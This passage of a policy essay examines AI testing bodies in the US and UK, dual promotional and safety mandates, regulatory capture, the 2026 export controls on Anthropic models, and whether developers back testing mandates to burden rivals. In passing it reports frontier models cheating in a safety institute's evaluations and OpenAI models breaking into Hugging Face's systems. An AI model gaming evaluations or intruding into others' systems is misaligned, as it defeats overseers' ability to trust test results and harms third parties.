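Promotion produces results that officials can count, such as investments, exports and signed agreements. Good policing mostly prevents accidents, and officials cannot count the accidents it prevented. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker divides effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is not, rewarding the first can make the worker neglect the second. For example, a teacher paid for pupils' test scores may stop encouraging their curiosity.

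Suppose the director of a testing body has one spare week of staff time. A week of testing would be worth 5 units to the public, and a week of outreach to companies would be worth 1. The director's superiors notice 90% of the benefits of outreach but only 10% of the benefits of testing:

credit for outreach = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

credit for testing = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

A director who wanted a larger budget would choose outreach. With these invented numbers, the director would gain by choosing testing only if it were worth more than nine times as much as outreach.

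Ministers have similar incentives. They can announce a new data centre before the next election, but they get little credit when a model does not help anyone build a weapon. These incentives change after a disaster, because a failure of policing is then easy to see.

This bias is not capture, since no company has influenced anyone, but a dual mandate also makes capture easier. Instead of asking for a favour, a developer that wants a shorter review can argue that delay would hold back innovation, and officials with a duty to promote AI have to take that argument seriously.

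One argument for combining the two duties is that a body responsible only for safety may delay useful products for too long, because the public blames it for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices the benefits lost to delay. A duty to promote AI would counter that caution, although another agency or the legislature could do the same from outside.

### Three American agencies that lost a promotional role

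The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and left the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe. At public hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to prevent a meltdown. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Reactor development went to one new agency, and the regulatory staff went to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

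After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. That is unsurprising, since many of the same people were doing the same work. Later critics complained instead that the regulator had become so cautious that it made reactors too expensive. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

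The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore areas for drilling, collected the revenue and inspected the rigs. It took in about $23 billion in 2008, so its success at raising revenue was very easy to measure. It had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded there, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that, from the start, revenue had given the service an incentive to promote drilling. The Interior Department dissolved the service and by October 2011 had divided its work among three separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

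Industry influence was also a problem at the service. Interior's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that an inspector had examined four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan offers another explanation in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, arguing that before the spill the service was largely doing what presidents, Congress and the public wanted, which was to produce more oil. If he is right, separating the inspectors from the revenue collectors would have had a limited effect, because the inspectors would still have worked for politicians who wanted more drilling. The new safety body issued stricter well-control rules in 2016, but the first Trump administration loosened them three years later.

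The third agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), kept its structure but lost part of its promotional duty. In May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Transportation officials assured the public that the airline was safe, although FAA staff had recommended three months earlier that it be recertified. That autumn Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's statutory duties and made safety its highest priority. But another part of the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

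Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation criticised the FAA for leaving too much certification work to Boeing's employees. The agency had lost its explicit duty to promote aviation more than 20 years earlier but still depended on Boeing for expertise.

These cases are a biased sample, since agencies with dual mandates become well known mainly when something goes wrong. They are better evidence about what happens when the promotional duty is removed. Officials can no longer cite that duty as a reason for leniency, but the regulator may keep the same staff, reliance on industry and political superiors. This could happen in AI testing if a new law created a body with no duty to promote AI, but its staff came from CAISI.

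### What the Commerce Department told CAISI to do

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change, gives CAISI a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. That duty does not include opposing American rules or treating American models leniently, though critics could easily read the new remit as an instruction to resist regulation in general.

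The duty could still affect testing. An official arguing in Brussels that European rules are unnecessary would not welcome a CAISI report that an American model is dangerous, because European officials could quote it. The remit also makes CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and requires it to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Yet CAISI is also to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The Commerce Department did not say which duties should come first if they conflicted.

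Lutnick's remarks were similarly mixed. At an awards ceremony a week before the announcement, he said people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the announcement, he said that national security standards would no longer limit innovators, but that AI systems would remain secure by those standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

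In a second essay, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk reduction towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie instead saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The remit supports both readings, because Commerce kept the dangerous-capability tests and added promotional duties.

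CAISI's publications are more informative than its name. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists public assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable with freely downloadable weights when it came out, but that it matched an OpenAI model released about six months earlier. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and the British institute jointly reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at cyberattacks. NIST lists no comparable assessment of an American model from that summer or autumn.

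A report that a Chinese model is weaker or less secure serves both of CAISI's duties, whereas a report that an American model is dangerous would serve only one. The pattern is therefore what we would expect from an agency with both duties. But there are innocent explanations too. CAISI can download many Chinese models without anyone's permission, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence. Publishing flaws in a widely used American model might also help attackers. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether CAISI drafted reports on American models and, if so, who decided not to publish them.

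### The British institute and the government's growth plans

The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable duty to promote the industry, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for attracting AI investment as well as for testing. In February 2025 the department announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the same day the institute took its present name. An agreement with OpenAI that July covered both security research with the institute and possible investment in British data centres.

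British ministers usually present the two aims as compatible. In a release about the institute's research, the UK government (2025) called AI central to its "mission of national renewal" and argued that testing would let the country use AI for cleaner energy and better public services. Companies benefit from this view too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's partnerships with the American and British testers as a way to build public trust in advanced AI. Strict tests can build that trust, probably better than lax ones over the long run. But the aims conflict when a test gives an alarming result shortly before a launch or an investment announcement.

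The AI Security Institute has published unwelcome findings anyway. In July 2026 it reported that frontier models had cheated in its evaluations. On November 29, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon.

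The letter shows that a tester inside a pro-growth government can raise an alarm in public. But it was not a hard test of independence, because the passages Burnham quoted did not accuse any company or ask for a particular model to be delayed. Many developers were also worried. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister says that people at leading labs, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. His four principles combined human control, transparency and independent checks with getting the most benefit from AI. A better test would come if the institute wanted to delay a model from a company about to invest heavily in Britain.

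### The American sequence of 2026

CAISI's leadership was unsettled even before its dispute with the White House over publication. In April, the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns as director within days and chose Chris Fall. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy chief Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A senior Commerce official gave this account to The Information, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

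President Trump's executive order of June 2 then gave part of the testing work to others, telling the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report and adds that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing.

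On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with the warning that led to the export controls on Fable 5. The Commerce Department's order the next day also covered Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

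Axios' *They screwed us* reports conflicting accounts of what came before. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official said the company had released the model knowing that users might bypass the safeguards. Some weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any threat.

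CAISI's testers seem to have been more satisfied with the safeguards than the officials who imposed the controls were. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the public heard this from Anthropic, and CAISI published no report that would let anyone check it.

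The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter seen by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

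Fall resigned in July, while Washington was rethinking how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. The new name is little guide to the centre's purpose, because Trump had ordered every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

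In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The public no longer got the centre's findings on leading American models, though CAISSI still published other work. NIST lists new guidance on incident response and a draft on measuring how much models help their users do harm.

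### Industry capture, political control or disorder

Some critics told the Associated Press that the new reporting line could lead officials to change or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. That could happen, but there is little evidence so far that developers caused these events. Companies would probably welcome fewer public reports on their models, yet no account of the June decision describes a developer asking for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Carpenter and Moss's third requirement is therefore not met, because there is no proof that the industry deliberately pushed for the change.

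The export controls are even harder to explain as capture by the industry, because they took a leading American developer's most powerful products off the market. Amazon, which gave the warning, sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the controls.

Political control explains more, since White House officials ordered the pause in public reports and later arranged to supervise the centre's leaders directly. Officials complained about Anthropic's manner as much as its models. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be "an attitude fix" that would leave everyone feeling safe and happy. A testing body cannot measure attitude, so a developer could pass every test and still lose access to its market.

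The strongest objection to this explanation is that elected leaders are supposed to direct government agencies, and the administration had real security concerns. A White House official also denied any connection with the company's earlier fight with the Pentagon. Secrecy may be sensible when a report could show attackers how to misuse a model, but that reason does not cover everything the administration has withheld. The administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

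Disorder explains much of the rest. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Cairncross and Bessent clashing over who should lead the response to Anthropic. Amazon took its warning to Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. Fall and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington. If one part of the government did give Anthropic approval before another imposed controls, confusion could explain the episode without any plan to punish the company.

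Political control best explains the halt in public reports and the new reporting line, because identifiable officials ordered both. The export controls look more like disorder combined with political hostility. Neither explanation rules out capture later. A developer that wanted to influence CAISI's findings would once have had to persuade technical staff in the Commerce Department, but might now need to persuade only the White House officials who supervise them.

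A dual mandate could explain why officials were willing to let CAISI publish on Chinese models but not American ones. It does not explain the export controls, because a government intent on promoting its AI industry would have had a strong reason to avoid them.

### Whether moving closer to the White House could help

Supporters of the new arrangement think it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre was weak when it was further from the White House. Its budget was small, and its testers' view of Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the June controls. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. If Fall's staff had been advising Bessent when Jassy called, they could have told him how serious the problem was before the government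 acted.

This argument is reasonable, but the gains were still hypothetical in November, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million. The White House also prioritises promotion. In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep American leadership in AI. Officials who report to people with that goal may find it easier to get their attention with good news.

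Some Republicans want CAISI to have influence and also to publish its research. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, reproduces a letter in which he supported the security agencies' role but asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that its research helped American companies compete. So even officials who care mainly about promoting AI have a reason to allow publication, though Budd's main example of useful work was CAISI's research on Chinese models.

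Closeness to political leaders is less risky when outsiders can see what the testers advised. The British institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, and he quoted their warning in public the next day. If CAISSI's officials gave the White House a similar warning about an American model, the public would probably learn of it only if the White House agreed to release the warning or someone leaked it.

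## Whether large developers back testing mandates to burden rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for compulsory tests of their own models. Critics suspect they did so because smaller competitors could not afford the tests. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains by supporting a burden that hurts its competitors more than itself. If the critics are right, a testing law could benefit the largest developers from its first day, even if no official favours them.

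### How a firm can profit from a new cost

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, is the classic account of how a firm can gain by making business more expensive for its competitors. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not need to go through a period of losses, and it can profit even if every rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

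A firm whose sales stay the same gains from a new cost if

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*

where Δ*p* is the rise in the market price and Δ*AC* is the rise in the firm's own average cost per unit.

The price rises because rivals with higher costs supply less. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large firm competes with many small ones. If the large firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δ*p* = Δ*MC* / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *s*)*η*))

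Here Δ*MC* is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, and *s* is the large firm's share of the market. *ε* measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and *η* measures how strongly small firms expand. Suppose *ε* is 1, *η* is 2, and a new rule raises the small firms' cost per extra unit by 7%. If they supply 20% of the market, the price rises by 2%. If they supply only 1%, it rises by about 0.14%. A dominant firm therefore gains little from burdening tiny rivals unless it expects them to grow.

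A developer pays for a safety test once per model, however many people use the model, so the test doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer. It can raise prices only if it drives small developers out of the market or discourages new ones from entering.

Suppose each developer must spend $5 million a year on testing:

| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
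|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm would lose money unless its profit margin was above 10%. If its departure let the largest firm raise prices by 0.2% without losing customers, the largest firm would earn an extra $20 million, or $15 million after its testing costs. With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and stays. The largest firm still pays $5 million but gains nothing, so it no longer has this reason to want the law. The firm with $600 million in revenue now pays the largest share of its revenue, about 17 times the share the largest firm pays.

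Some economists doubt that such strategies succeed. *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, a 1990 Cato Institute article, calls the theory behind them no more valid than the older theory of predatory pricing. But this doubt applies less to government rules than to private schemes, because a rival cannot avoid a law by switching suppliers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell liquor while the legal shops were closed. The two groups did not have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could support it quietly.

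In AI, the Baptists would be safety and consumer groups with no models to sell, and the bootleggers would be large developers. But one company can be both. Anthropic's leaders, for example, may fear what AI could do and also notice that a rule would hurt a competitor.

The details a supporter asks for in a rule are better evidence of motive than general praise, which reveals little. A bootlegger wants liquor shops closed but does not want the police to pursue illegal sellers. Similarly, a developer that only wanted to burden its rivals would be expected to oppose exemptions for small firms and strict enforcement against itself.

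### The charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he was responding to a post by Jack Clark, and he mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he may have had his own commercial reasons for wanting light regulation.

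Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, was written to exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers.

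The exemption is good evidence against the charge, because it removes the cost advantage in the worked example. The point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are not trying to build competing ones. Anthropic could want these customers to thrive and still want start-ups that build rival models to fail.

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, such as a testing process that is more rigorous for frontier models than for others. Sacks then warned that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says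 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

Whether tougher tests for frontier models would help challengers, as Amodei expects, depends on how the law defines the frontier. Suppose a challenger is three months behind the leader and a review takes one month. If only the best models in the world need a review, the leader waits and the challenger does not, so the gap shrinks to two months. If every model above a fixed level of ability needs one, the challenger also waits a month once its model reaches that level, so the gap stays at three months.

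### What developers supported and where the money went

Anthropic's record on earlier bills does not fit the accusation well. In 2024 California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing for many advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Anthropic pressed for amendments, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he later explained that he had worried about precise tests that would soon be out of date, and said that the company does not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it.

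A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork would have welcomed detailed tests. Amodei also says that Anthropic objected that SB 1047's size cut-off was too low. But looser rules would have benefited Anthropic too, so its amendments don't prove that it was acting in the public interest.

SB 53 is weaker evidence about testing mandates, because it does not require outside tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and OpenAI reportedly used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters.

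OpenAI has since moved towards regulation. On September 9, 2026, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments, incident reports and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. It had already pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On September 15, it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

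OpenAI had several possible reasons for the change that don't involve a wish to hurt start-ups. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which may have changed its view of the risks or made it want to repair its reputation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry also faced a backlash from both parties. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to help write it.

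People in the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). NOTUS reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave the group $12.5 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026). Meta backed its own super PACs, listed in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

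The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two rival networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in a congressional primary, out of $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. He lost in June. Leading the Future campaigned against him, although OpenAI publicly named his law that month as part of the foundation for a federal one. Brockman donated to Leading the Future personally, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, but they show that one of its leaders was funding opponents of regulation while the company was asking for some.

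Elon Musk of xAI and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied in May 2026 against an executive order that offered only a voluntary review. Their opposition suggests that testing mandates don't reliably enrich large developers, since we would expect most of these companies to favour mandates that did.

This division could mean that developers' leaders disagree about the dangers, or that a mandate would cost some developers much more than others. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, so a law requiring what Anthropic already does would cost it little, while Meta or xAI would have to change more. The burdened rivals would then be other large developers, which an exemption for small firms would not protect. I find no direct evidence of a plan to burden rivals this way, and a sincere company would also recommend the practices it already follows.

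### OpenAI's June 2026 framework

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its plan for a federal law, on June 2, 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the plan has the same title.

OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce risks but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same frontier risks.

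This plan would be a poor way of holding back competitors, because a small developer could release its model after a bad result or while still waiting in the queue. It looks more like an attempt to limit regulation, since it would replace state laws with a federal test that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that disclosure and later lawsuits are workable checks on most risks but cannot undo a catastrophe. It suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension rather than automatic permission.

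OpenAI did accept some real obligations. Developers would need annual independent audits, could face penalties for breaking the rules, and would not get blanket protection from liability by following the law. In June the company rejected a power to stop releases, but by September it was asking for "gates", which may imply that power.

Parts of the framework could still favour established companies. OpenAI wrote that the rules should not lock today's industry structure into law, but it gave no numerical threshold for the size or ability at which they would apply. The institute warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier, depending on where that threshold is set and who pays. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. A newcomer waiting for CAISI's evaluation could therefore release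 its model but not sell it to the government, while a company with a completed evaluation could do both.

### Who would pay under different cut-offs

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which should cost less than repeated testing. Their cut-offs matter more as models for a federal testing law. California's two bills and the two companies' proposals draw the line in different places:

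| Bill or proposal | Who must comply | A start-up with $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million or use a set amount of computing power | Covered if it builds such a model |
| SB 53 | For the main duties, developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Exempt from the main duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Covered only if it trains such a model and spends over $1 billion |
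| OpenAI's framework | Developers of the most capable models | Unclear |

The figures for SB 53 come from eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, and Anthropic (2026) set out its own cut-offs in a framework published eight days after OpenAI's. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, Anthropic's cut-offs would cover a newcomer that had raised billions but sold very little. Such a company might be Anthropic's most serious future competitor, so critics could cite this as evidence that Anthropic wants to burden rivals. But there is also a safety reason to cover the company, since it could build a dangerous model before it had many customers. A $5 million test would add only 0.5% to a research budget of $1 billion.

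The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing. The British institute's entire budget, £66 million a year, gives a rough idea of the cost. If five developers split it equally, each would pay about £13 million ($18 million). That is roughly 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reportedly on course for in August 2026, but 3.6% for a company with revenue of $500 million and 36% for one with $50 million.

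The estimate is crude, because the institute does more than test models and developers would have their own costs, such as staff time and delayed launches. But it suggests that the newspaper is right about small firms unless the law exempts them. For a company just above the cut-off, the expense would be noticeable but not ruinous. SB 1047's cut-off would have worked similarly, since $5 million is at most 5% of the $100 million or more that a developer would already have spent on a model above it.

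Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have more reason to worry about failing a test than about paying for it. If testers find that a closed model helps with cyberattacks, its developer can add filters on its own servers and watch for misuse. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A test could therefore stop an open release and allow a closed one, even if the two models had the same abilities.

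The companies' positions on open weights broadly match their interests. In July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, more than 50 technology companies backed a letter against broad limits. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, signed the letter, and OpenAI later added its support. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

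Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. The tests would then show whether open models were more dangerous.

That is a fair principle if the tests measure real danger, but it would burden some developers more than others. An American law could bind Meta much more easily than a Chinese developer whose model is already on computers around the world. Amodei himself writes that testing would have to be global to be effective. Until it is, American makers of open-weight models could bear most of the burden while Chinese competitors avoid it.

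### What support for a mandate reveals

A developer that supports a testing mandate presumably prefers it to what it expects without one. For OpenAI in June 2026, the alternative was a growing set of state laws, so a single federal law with a weak evaluator could be attractive even if it did not burden competitors. Developers can therefore support a mandate because they fear something stricter, as well as out of sincere concern or a wish to burden rivals.

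The terms a company asks for help narrow down its motives. Anthropic accepted that its own releases could be blocked, opposed letting compliance protect developers from state liability claims, and wanted small developers exempted. These terms are hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups. They fit better with a plan to burden other large developers or makers of open-weight models, but they are also what we would expect from a company that believes its own warnings. Proving capture requires evidence of intent, and none has been made public so far.

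Motive also does not determine whether a rule is good, so it would be equally mistaken to reject a useful test because Anthropic might profit from it or to accept a useless one because OpenAI seemed sincere. Kahn compares AI testing to food safety rules, which large restaurant chains can probably follow more cheaply than small ones. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

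Developers have given up fairly little by supporting a mandate so far, because Congress has not passed one. Anthropic's $20 million donation was about 0.03% of its expected annual revenue. A developer's position will be better evidence of its motives once a government tester has told it to hold back a finished model while a competitor's is on sale.

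## Whether a legal duty to test raises or lowers the risk of capture

When testing is voluntary, a developer can respond to an unwelcome request by ending the tester's access. A legal duty to submit models would make that illegal or at least expensive. But if the tester could also delay a release, its decisions would matter far more to the developer, which would have a stronger reason to try to influence the tester in other ways. Aircraft and drug regulators have had such powers for decades, and both effects appear in their records.

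### Three regimes compared

| | Voluntary access | Compulsory access without a power to block | Compulsory approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The British institute and CAISSI today | OpenAI's June 2026 proposal | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal; the MONITOR Act |
| **Developer's threat to leave** | Stop sharing models | Keep the model out of the country | Keep the model out of the country |
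| **Value of a favourable finding** | Reassures customers and legislators | The same, plus easier sales to government | Permission to release the model |
| **Tester's legal remedies** | None | Penalties for withholding a model or information | The same penalties, plus refusing or withdrawing approval |

Anthropic's proposal is based on aircraft certification, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

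Even when testing is compulsory, a developer can still threaten to keep a model out of a country. In 2024, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Such a threat would be much less credible in the United States, where the largest developers have their headquarters and many of their customers.

Compulsory access without a power to block has advantages over the other two arrangements, because the developer cannot refuse and less money depends on the result, but it does not remove the risk of capture. Under the missed-deadline rule in OpenAI's version, a company could gain from a slow or underfunded tester without disputing a finding. CAISI would also have to develop many of its methods with the companies it tested. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to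 influence from the most technically capable party.

The institute also sees an advantage in making testing compulsory. When an American agency changes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons. OpenAI's plan did not mention this process, but a testing law could require it. Officials and developers negotiate voluntary access in private, and outsiders may never learn what either side gave up.

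### What a 30-day delay is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would add 10% to that revenue and a tester wants to hold it back for 30 days:

$185 million × 10% × 30 ≈ $550 million

CAISI's allocation is about $10 million a year, so the delay would cost Anthropic about 55 times the annual budget of the office that ordered it. Even a one-day delay would cost more than $18 million.

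This figure is revenue, not profit, and some customers would buy the model a month later. But the loss could be larger if customers switched permanently to a competitor.

A company deciding how much to spend on influence could estimate its value as

value of influence = Δ*q* × *L*

where *L* is the loss from an unfavourable decision and Δ*q* is how much the company can raise the probability of avoiding it. If lobbyists, lawyers and friendly experts raised that probability by only five percentage points, they would be worth about $27.5 million, nearly three times the tester's budget.

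Under voluntary access, *L* cannot exceed the cost of ignoring the tester. If releasing the model against official advice would cost Anthropic $50 million in bad publicity and lost goodwill, the same five points would be worth $2.5 million. With these numbers, compulsory approval makes influence 11 times as valuable.

It does not make capture 11 times as likely. Threatening to end access costs a developer almost nothing, whereas lobbying costs money, can become public and often fails. A developer might also spend some of the $27.5 million on better safety evidence, which would help the public.

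### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had the powers that supporters of compulsory AI testing want. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX in the United States without the FAA's approval, and no other American regulator could grant it. Yet the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "regulatory capture" at the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight before the plane's two crashes.

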